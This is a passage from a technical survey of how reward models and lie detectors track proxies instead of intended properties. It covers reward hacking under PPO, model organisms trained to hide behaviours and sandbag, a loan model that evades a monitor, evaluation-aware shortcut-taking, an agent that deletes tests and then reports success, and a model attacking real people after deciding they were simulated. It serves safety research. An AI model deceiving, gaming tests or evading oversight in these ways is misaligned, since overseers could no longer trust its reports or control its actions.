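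Of these two reward models, the ordinary one had higher RewardBench accuracy in all four categories. But when each picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt, a language model judge preferred the consistency-trained model's picks in up to 59% of cases. The judge had also written the paraphrases, so a human comparison would be more convincing.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Some newer reward models, called *generative reward models*, write out an assessment of the two answers before giving a verdict. These assessments offer another way to look for proxies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B, which is a general-purpose language model, and RRM-32B, which was trained specifically to judge answers. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

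Lai and colleagues used each of them to train a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, called the *policy*. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred its answer and −1 if not. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusted the policy to increase this reward. All other settings were the same.

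The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average score on tests of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation also rose, but with RRM-32B it collapsed. The policy had found answers that RRM-32B preferred but that were not better. These answers probably didn't win by being extremely long, because any answer more than about 50% longer than the fixed one automatically received −1.

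To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the reasons the two reward models gave for their correct verdicts. In the paper's illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to scan.

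The paper defines three measures:

- **Label accuracy** is ordinary pairwise accuracy.
- **Spurious correctness** is the share of the *correct* verdicts whose stated reason does not match a reference explanation.
- **The fidelity score** is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching reason.

It follows that

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written comments, this gives 0.747 × (1 − 0.590) = 0.306. The table shows the results for HelpSteer3, PPE-Preference (people's votes between chatbot answers) and RewardBench 2 (the successor to RewardBench).

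| Benchmark | Reward model | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
| | RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| PPE-Preference | Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| | RRM-32B | 65.1% | 62.4% | 24.5% |

### How well fidelity predicts training

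Lai and colleagues also trained new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version of each earned a reward for every correct verdict. The other, which they call R-Align, earned it only if the stated reason also matched the reference. They used each reward model to train a policy and correlated the policies' average test scores with the reward models' benchmark results. The correlation with label accuracy was 0.366 on HelpSteer3 and 0.382 and 0.220 on the other two benchmarks. The correlation with fidelity was 0.947, 0.924 and 0.963, respectively.

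These correlations appear to rest on only seven reward models, and six of those come from two starting models, so the points are not independent. Even if they were, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about −0.5 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.366 and from about 0.7 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.947.

One reward model, RRM-32B, also accounts for much of the contrast. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity on HelpSteer3. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for label accuracy is about 0.65 on both, while for fidelity it is 0.81 and 0.92. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but label accuracy now appears to be useful too. The clearest finding from the seven data points is that label accuracy did not reveal the problem with RRM-32B.

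Training the reward models for better reasons produced better policies. The policy's average score, initially 53.9, rose to 59.4 after training with the 14-billion-parameter reward model rewarded only for correct verdicts, and to 61.7 with the R-Align version. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 57.6 and 59.7, respectively.

Smaller differences in fidelity did not track policy performance as closely. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts alone raised its label accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% and lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%. Yet the policy trained with it scored 59.4, slightly higher than the 59.1 for the policy trained with the original Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-8B, fidelity rose by about a point and the policy scored half a point lower. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

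### Who decides what the right reason is

The fidelity score depends heavily on one language model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether each reward model's reason matched them. When Lai and colleagues scored Gemini-3-Pro as a reward model, it had the lowest spurious correctness of the models they tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%. It may be the best judge, but a model is also likely to agree with explanations it wrote.

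For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro worked from comments by three human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks, it was told only which answer had won and had to explain why. If people had voted for an answer because it was long and sounded confident, Gemini-3-Pro would probably still have given a more respectable reason, and a reward model that gave the true reason would have been counted as spurious.

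Lai and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro's judgements with people's on 53 items from HelpSteer3, all with reasons written by Qwen3-14B. Agreement was good, with an F1 score of 0.90. But the people were asked whether two explanations matched, not whether the reference explanation was right. The paper also acknowledges that a pair of answers can have more than one good explanation.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address some of these problems in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split the reasons that human experts had written for HelpSteer3 into short, specific points, then measured what share of these points each of 19 language models made when judging the same answers. Each of a model's points could match only one of the experts', so a vague remark could not earn credit more than once. Two different language models did the matching, and their results agreed almost perfectly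 (R² = 0.98).

OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini scored almost 50% lower on its reasons. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the right reply. o3's reason was that the other reply's advertisements were too long. o3-mini's reason was that the chosen reply described its advertisements as "Under 100 Characters", a rule that would pick the wrong reply whenever that description was false. Even the best models in the comparison recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

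None of this shows that the stated reason caused the verdict. A reward model might score the sympathetic reply higher because it is sympathetic, but cite its bullet points because they are easy to describe. It might also score the reply higher because of its bullet points but cite its empathy, and the fidelity score would count that as a success. Training a reward model to give approved reasons could make this second case more common.

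The training results are some evidence against that worry. The policy never receives the written reasons, only +1 or −1. If R-Align had improved only the reasons and not the verdicts, the policies should have come out the same, but they did better. By the same argument, RRM-32B's problem must have been in its verdicts on the policy's answers. A more direct check would be to have people compare a sample of those answers and see how often RRM-32B was right.

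### Taking away the question

Researchers can test a reward model without relying on its stated reasons by changing the input and seeing whether the verdict changes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models that score worked mathematics solutions by how likely they are to be correct. They generated several solutions to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure called *best-of-n*. They then repeated the selection with the problem deleted from the reward model's input, and again with a different problem in its place.

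The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four sets of mathematics problems. The first two rows use the best of 16 solutions, and the last two use the best of 8.

| Solutions written by | Reward model | No selection | Right problem | No problem | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
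| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Selecting solutions with the reward models still produced between 71% and 93% of the original improvement when the problem was left out of the models' input. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is internally consistent, and much less on whether it answers the question.

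The last column shows that the reward models made some use of the problem. If they had ignored it, a wrong problem would have done no more harm than a missing one, but it removed nearly all of the improvement in three of the four rows. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the numbers in the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this shifted the scores more than deleting the problem did, so the reward model was comparing the numbers in the solution with those in the question.

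The small effect of deleting the problem also has an innocent explanation. Worked solutions usually repeat the important facts from the problem, and a teacher who saw only the solution could still spot a mistake in the algebra. All the candidates were attempts at the same problem, so few can have failed by answering a different one. Among such candidates, consistency is a useful guide to correctness. It would fail on an error-free solution to a slightly different problem, and a policy that learns to score highly on the reward model might start to produce such solutions.

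### Length, then and now

The best-known proxy in reward models is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length. The correlation starts in the training data, where the answers people preferred tend to be longer. Some of this is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more useful content, but it becomes a problem when a reward model scores an answer higher for length that adds nothing.

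According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), balancing the lengths in the training data and separating length from the rest of the score both weakened the link between length and reward. But both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper argues that correcting one bias can push a policy towards another.

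Several newer reward models have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong solution averaging about 184 words, a correct one averaging about 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging about 477. A reward model that tracks only correctness should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

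An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two solutions were about the same length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded. Anyone who tested it only on padded solutions would have concluded that it could recognise correct mathematics. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, did worse when the correct solution was padded and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

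Fein and colleagues reduced the problem in both directions without retraining. They averaged the reward model's activations for padded solutions and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed that component from the activations before the model calculated its score. For the DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

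Other proxies were harder to remove this way. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues found no direction whose removal reduced this agreement without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage.

Length also still matters during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one test, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When the researchers adjusted the reward for length, the average stayed almost the same, at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the test still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

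### What a benchmark score predicts

The collapse under RRM-32B was one case. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, examined more broadly whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it will be. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and never published before. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. (Lai and colleagues split these items into pairs, which is why their accuracies are higher.)

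Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on those tests.

The results were different for PPO. The researchers trained a policy, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. Some reward models started from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Others started from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or had been trained only on other prompts. Three were made deliberately bad by reversing the preferences in their training data. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO training.

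| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, other prompts only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but above about 50, the score no longer predicted policy quality for reward models from the policy's own family. The best policy, which scored 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with other benchmarks.

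These results fit several explanations, only some of which involve proxies. The nine similar reward models might have produced similar policies because they all tracked quality well enough. They might also have shared the same proxies, since they started from related models and learned from much of the same data. Or the training may have changed the policies too little to reveal differences between the reward models, because PPO included a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Malik and colleagues also reported the best version of each policy from any point in training, which would have hidden the decline if a policy had improved for a while and then begun to exploit a proxy.

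The failure of the Llama-based reward models is more suggestive of reliance on a proxy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, and Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between reward and the writing styles of particular language models. A reward model that favours a foreign style might push the policy towards that style instead of towards better answers. But a reward model can also fail in PPO without relying on any proxy. Malik and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a policy needs more than accuracy from a reward model. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the policy has little to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect.

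### Low error, high regret

A good held-out score does not guarantee that a reward model will lead to a good policy. In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a policy with high *regret*, meaning that the policy is much worse than the best one available.

Suppose the true quality of an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one kind that the policy writes once in 10,000 times, perhaps an answer that refers to a nonexistent proof. These answers are worth 0, but the reward model scores them 2. Its average error is 2/10,000, or 0.0002. A held-out test of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

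Best-of-16 is fairly safe with this reward model. Only about 0.16% of prompts will have an answer of the bad kind among the 16, so on the rest the reward model picks the best answer available.

Now suppose that PPO trains the policy with the usual penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, and that the strength of the penalty, β, is 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used. If training finds the best solution to this problem, the probability of each answer y becomes proportional to

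original probability of y × e^(score(y)/β)

An ordinary answer scores at most 1, so its probability is multiplied by at most e^20. A bad answer scores 2, so its probability is multiplied by e^40. The odds of a bad answer therefore rise by a factor of at least e^20, or about 485 million. They start at 1 to 9,999 and end at more than 48,000 to 1. The trained policy produces almost only bad answers, and its regret is close to the maximum.

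The rare groups in the full-stop example stay rare unless the users change, but policy training finds answers that the reward model overrates and makes them common. In practice, training may never find an overrated answer that rare, which is one reason policies often turn out better than the worst case.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret. The rarer the overrated answers are in the data, the lower the error has to be. In the example, an average error of 0.0002 was not low enough, and if the overrated answers had been ten times rarer, 0.00002 would not have been either.

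## When the labels do not mark the intended property

Accuracy measures only how often a detector agrees with the labels. If the labels mark something other than the intended property, a detector can score perfectly without tracking that property, and a detector that does track it can score badly.

Suppose researchers ask a language model 1,000 questions, sometimes with a prompt that encourages lying, and label every wrong answer a lie. Half of the answers are right. Of the 500 wrong ones, 300 are lies and 200 are honest mistakes. The table compares a detector that flags exactly the lies with one that flags exactly the wrong answers.

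| Answers | Number | Label | Lie detector agrees with label | Error detector agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | Honest | 500 | 500 |
| Lies | 300 | Lie | 300 | 300 |
| Honest mistakes | 200 | Lie | 0 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | | 800 (80%) | 1,000 (100%) |

With correct labels, the two scores would swap. In the full-stop example the labels were correct, so the few unusual requests lowered the proxy's score. Here the 200 unusual answers count in the proxy's favour, and collecting more of them would lower the lie detector's score.

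Most researchers exclude simple mistakes by checking that the model can answer the question in other circumstances, but subtler labelling errors remain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe one from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A church's chatbot has a prompt containing the statement that the staff are aware of rodents in the building. When a visitor asks about this, the chatbot admits it but invents reassuring details, including a pest control company. MASK checks the reply only against that statement, so it labels the reply honest. A detector that flagged the inventions would be marked wrong. This matters less for MASK's main purpose, comparing how often different models lie.

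Labels can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. In the Harm Pressure data, a user asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous science and says that the right answer would help to build a weapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gets the question right when it is phrased harmlessly. In *Did you lie?*, Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had another language model check the key. The second model disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (66% + 87%)/2, or about 77%. The real effect is uncertain, because a model that believes a wrong answer can still lie about it. Anthropic researchers had separately generated a version of the data that had almost no outright errors.

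### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. This is their main concern, and better answer keys would not solve it. Developers can find other misleading behaviour, such as flattery, by measuring what a model does, and then train it away, but a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever anyone was measuring.

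One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Changing what the target believes separates the two, because a poker player stops bluffing once the opponent has seen the cards.

Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to process loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it read the summary and made the decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically. The monitor did not penalise these summaries, and the second copy could still tell from them whom to reject.

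The model may have planned to hide nationality from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing critically about some applicants, with no representation of the monitor. The summaries would look the same in either case. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they say that only further experiments could settle it. For example, one could tell the model that the monitor had been switched off and see whether the summaries changed. Until someone does, we can't tell whether a detector of strategic deception is right not to flag these summaries.

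Role-play makes labels ambiguous in a different way. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as a novelist who writes a lying character is not trying to deceive the reader.

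To test this, Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be most likely to write such prompts. It often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers for the MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real applications. This suggests that the model can recognise the scenarios as artificial. It does not show that the model was treating them as artificial when it replied to them, since the question may have raised the idea.

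A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to establish what a model believes, then label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When they later told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen. After most MASK prompts, the same request made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, the claim to be Qwen was sincere, and a label based on its usual answer would wrongly mark that claim as a lie.

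Gemini may simply have been obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt this because Gemini easily dropped the identity when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or named an obviously fictional character. An obedient model might also drop an identity it was told to "pretend" to have, since a request to stop role-playing plainly applies to pretending. But the MASK prompts do not say "pretend" either, so the plausibility of the assigned identity seems to matter.

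### Lies with and without an intention to mislead

Researchers can avoid some of these questions by dropping intention from the definition of lying. Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, counts a model as lying when it generates a statement it believes is false. EleutherAI contrasts this with what the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls the traditional definition, under which the speaker must also intend the listener to believe the statement. Someone who says "Great weather today" in heavy rain is lying by the Liars' Bench definition but not by the traditional one.

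The table gives each condition its own column. The belief-only definition requires a "yes" in the first column, and the traditional definition requires a "yes" in both.

| Case | States something it believes false | Intends to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A trader knowingly denies having received a tip | Yes | Yes |
| A model announces a deceptive answer, then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg | Yes | No |
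| A model picks a wrong answer to a weapons question and explains that it did so on purpose | Yes | No |
| Gemini claims to be Qwen after a prompt has changed its belief | No | No |
| An agent reports only the parts of a task that went well, to hide a failure | No | Yes |

Liars' Bench labels the Ankara reply deceptive. The weapons example comes from Smith and colleagues, who saw Gemma 3 27B give such replies to an early version of the Harm Pressure prompts. A detector of intent to mislead should flag neither reply, but it would be scored as wrong on both.

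The belief-only definition is more practical because false statements are easier to elicit and label than plots. But applying it still requires knowing what the model believes in the conversation where it speaks, so reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs remain a problem. Both definitions leave out the agent in the last row, which deceives without stating anything false. EleutherAI expects omissions and distorted reports of this kind to become more important as models take on longer tasks.

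### Other sources of labels

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the reasoning states a plan to deceive, the label is rarely in doubt. But if all the researchers' examples of deception are of this kind, stated intent becomes a proxy for deception, and the test cannot show whether a detector would catch a model that deceived without stating its plan.

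Fine-tuning, or further training, is another source of labeled examples. Developers can train a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true, then train it to deny the claim. They still have to check that the model came to believe the claim, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they also train it to hide the belief, this check becomes harder.

Observing models on real tasks can reveal actions that conflict with their statements, which is better evidence of belief than two conflicting statements. For example, a software agent may delete failing tests and then say that its tests passed. Such cases are also messier, and many may be reflexes learned in training. Smith and colleagues still consider this approach one of the more promising directions.

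A developer might also train a detector on simple lies and hope it works on strategic deception. It might, but nobody could confirm that without the missing examples of strategic deception.

One of their proposals for future work needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them receives the detector's verdicts. If that player wins much more than half of the games, the verdicts are useful. The detector could still be tracking a proxy, though. In Werewolf, the players with the secret role do most of the lying, so a detector could help by recognising the role rather than the lies.

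### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the chain of thought. They wanted *model organisms*, which are models trained to show a known behaviour so that others can test detectors on them. They adopted the belief-only definition, surveyed seven families of existing organisms, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

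Many of those organisms were based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. When the researchers asked the ordinary version 160 questions about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, 31 of its answers were false confessions. Two newer models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, gave one and four false confessions, respectively.

The researchers built their own organisms from these two Qwen models. They chose seven hidden behaviours:

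- treating the user as female, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender
- treating the user as male, with the same denial
- underperforming on maths questions asked in English
- dodging requests that could increase animal suffering
- praising the work of users who seem to be Anthropic researchers
- inventing citations about AI safety
- promoting itself over rival models

The researchers tried to build 14 organisms, one for each of seven behaviours in each of two models, but one did not lie consistently enough to use. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt that told the model to reason openly about the behaviour and deny it in its replies. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions written for the purpose, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had another model make small corrections. They then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the corrected responses.

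When asked to translate a diary-like sentence into French, one model organism reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine "contente". When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew, but replied that it had no information.

To check for the beliefs, the researchers first discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But training had included written reasoning, so an organism might have learned to write such reasoning without holding the belief. They therefore also gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks in which the belief was relevant but unmentioned, such as a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of the questions, the maths organisms reasoned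 about underperforming. These are good results, since a model with the belief need not reveal it every time, but they cover only six of the 13 organisms.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors:

- **The Apollo probe** averages its score over the activations from the model's reply. It follows a design by Apollo Research.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe** reads the activations where the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether it just lied.
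- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.
- **The judge**, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the chain of thought and the reply and rates its confidence that the model lied.

They trained the first three detectors separately for each model, including each organism, and set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies. For comparison, they collected about 5,000 answers to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on these prompted lies in more capable models.

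The table gives median results for the detectors that do not read the chain of thought.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy also fell, though much less, from 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models to 0.82 on the trained lies.

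Part of the Apollo probe's failure came from its threshold, since its AUROC of 0.75 was still well above chance.

To test whether training was responsible, the researchers gave an original Qwen model the system prompts for the gender behaviours instead of training it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored at or near chance, so they could not detect this kind of lie even when a prompt produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

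Fine-tuning may have caused that drop by removing the sign that the probe relied on while the model went on lying. Or it may have made some of the denials automatic rather than deceptive, in which case the probe was right not to flag them and the labels were wrong. The tests on new tasks count against the second explanation, at least for the gender and maths organisms, but cannot rule it out. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect detector might score below 100%.

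### The circularity problem

The judge's score warrants more caution because the researchers used the chain of thought to decide which responses to keep. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its chain of thought reveals the hidden belief in 60 of them. A researcher who can verify only those 60 leaves out the other 40. If a judge catches 54 of the 60 and none of the 40, it scores 90% on the lies that were kept but catches only 54% of all the lies.

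A different verification method would not remove this problem. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified collection therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect in at least one setting. Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by choosing model organisms whose replies did not reveal that they were lying. But nobody knows whether lies that one method can verify are also easier for other methods to detect.

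How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. The paper's *weak hope* is that a lie detector can be one of several tools for auditing a model, where it may help even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. Researchers can then label examples by what the model did, such as pursuing a hidden goal, without proving what it believed. The *strong hope* is that a detector could support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". That requires labels for what the model believes, which is where the circularity arises.

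Suppose an auditor thinks a model's denial of a hidden goal is equally likely to be honest or a lie. If a detector is right about 65% of lies and 65% of honest denials, a verdict of "honest" lowers the chance of a lie from 50% to 35%. With 91% for both, the chance falls to 9%. The best detector without access to the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies by GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study. But the 9% figure is right only if error rates measured on prompted lies hold for the model under audit, and the results for the organisms suggest that they would not. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak one is still plausible.

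### Models that suspect a test

Using any of these labels also means assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that suspects it is being tested may lie less often, play along with a scenario it takes for fiction, or, as Cooney and colleagues warn, lie in ways that are easier to detect than its lies in deployment would be.

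A hint in the prompt can strongly change the behaviour that researchers collect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The hint made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

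In a pool of equal numbers of Fable 5.2's runs with and without the hint, 83% of the runs with a shortcut would lack the hint, compared with 42% of the others. A detector that checked only for the absence of the hint would therefore have an AUROC of 0.71. Suspicion that arises without a hint could become a proxy in the same way, and researchers would find it harder to notice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour had changed.

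Researchers cannot simply discard every example in which a model calls the situation a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

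## Counterfactual tests: changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test compares a detector's scores for two inputs that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. The experimenter creates the difference, so the result does not depend on which features occur together in a dataset. Several tests described earlier work this way: Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements, Wang and colleagues put harmless words into harmful sentence forms, and reWordBench changed the format of answers.

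### Two effects

Write s for the detector's score. Write x[z, a] for the version of an input x in which the intended property has the value z and a proxy feature has the value a, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. An *invariance test* changes the proxy and keeps the property fixed. A *sensitivity test* changes the property and keeps the proxy fixed. Each yields an average change in score over many pairs:

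invariance effect = average of s(x[z, 1]) − s(x[z, 0])

sensitivity effect = average of s(x[1, a]) − s(x[0, a])

A detector that tracks the property should have an invariance effect near zero and a large sensitivity effect. The two tests together have four possible outcomes.

| Invariance effect | Sensitivity effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Large | The detector responds to the property and not to this proxy |
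| Large | Large | It responds to both |
| Large | Near zero | It responds to the proxy and not to the property |
| Near zero | Near zero | It responds to neither |

Neither test is enough on its own. A detector that gives every input the same score passes every invariance test, because its invariance effect is zero for any proxy. A detector that responds to both the property and a proxy can still pass every sensitivity test.

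An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If adding a bulleted list raises half of the scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, the invariance effect is zero even though every score changed. Reporting the average absolute change and the share of verdicts that flip helps reveal such changes.

### A reward model that favours length

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to an answer's score if the answer is correct and 0.8 if it is long. Its sensitivity effect for correctness is 0.5 and its invariance effect for length is 0.8. The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to three kinds of answer pairs.

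| Pair | Score difference | Probability of preferring the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer long, wrong answer short | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Both the same length | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Right answer short, wrong answer long | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0.43 |

Suppose a model's score rises with both correctness and length, but a longer wrong answer always outscores a shorter right one. Pairwise accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, so the model is right on every pair where the right answer is longer or the two are equally long, and wrong on every pair where the right answer is shorter. If the right answer is longer in 90% of held-out pairs and shorter in the rest, the model's accuracy is 90%. That figure does not show that length affects the score more than correctness does.

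Comparing average scores does not separate the two influences either. Suppose 90% of the correct answers in a collection are long, but only 10% of the wrong ones are. Correct answers then score higher on average by 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.14, more than twice the true effect of correctness. A reward model that ignored correctness would still show a gap of 0.64 from length alone. Counterfactual pairs give 0.5 for correctness and 0.8 for length, whatever the mix of answers.

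### From edited reviews to contrast sets

Much of the current work builds on two projects from around 2020. In one, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), paid online workers revised film reviews to make negative ones positive and positive ones negative. They had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The film and its genre stayed the same in both versions, so they no longer predicted the label.

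The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the original reviews, the revised ones or both.

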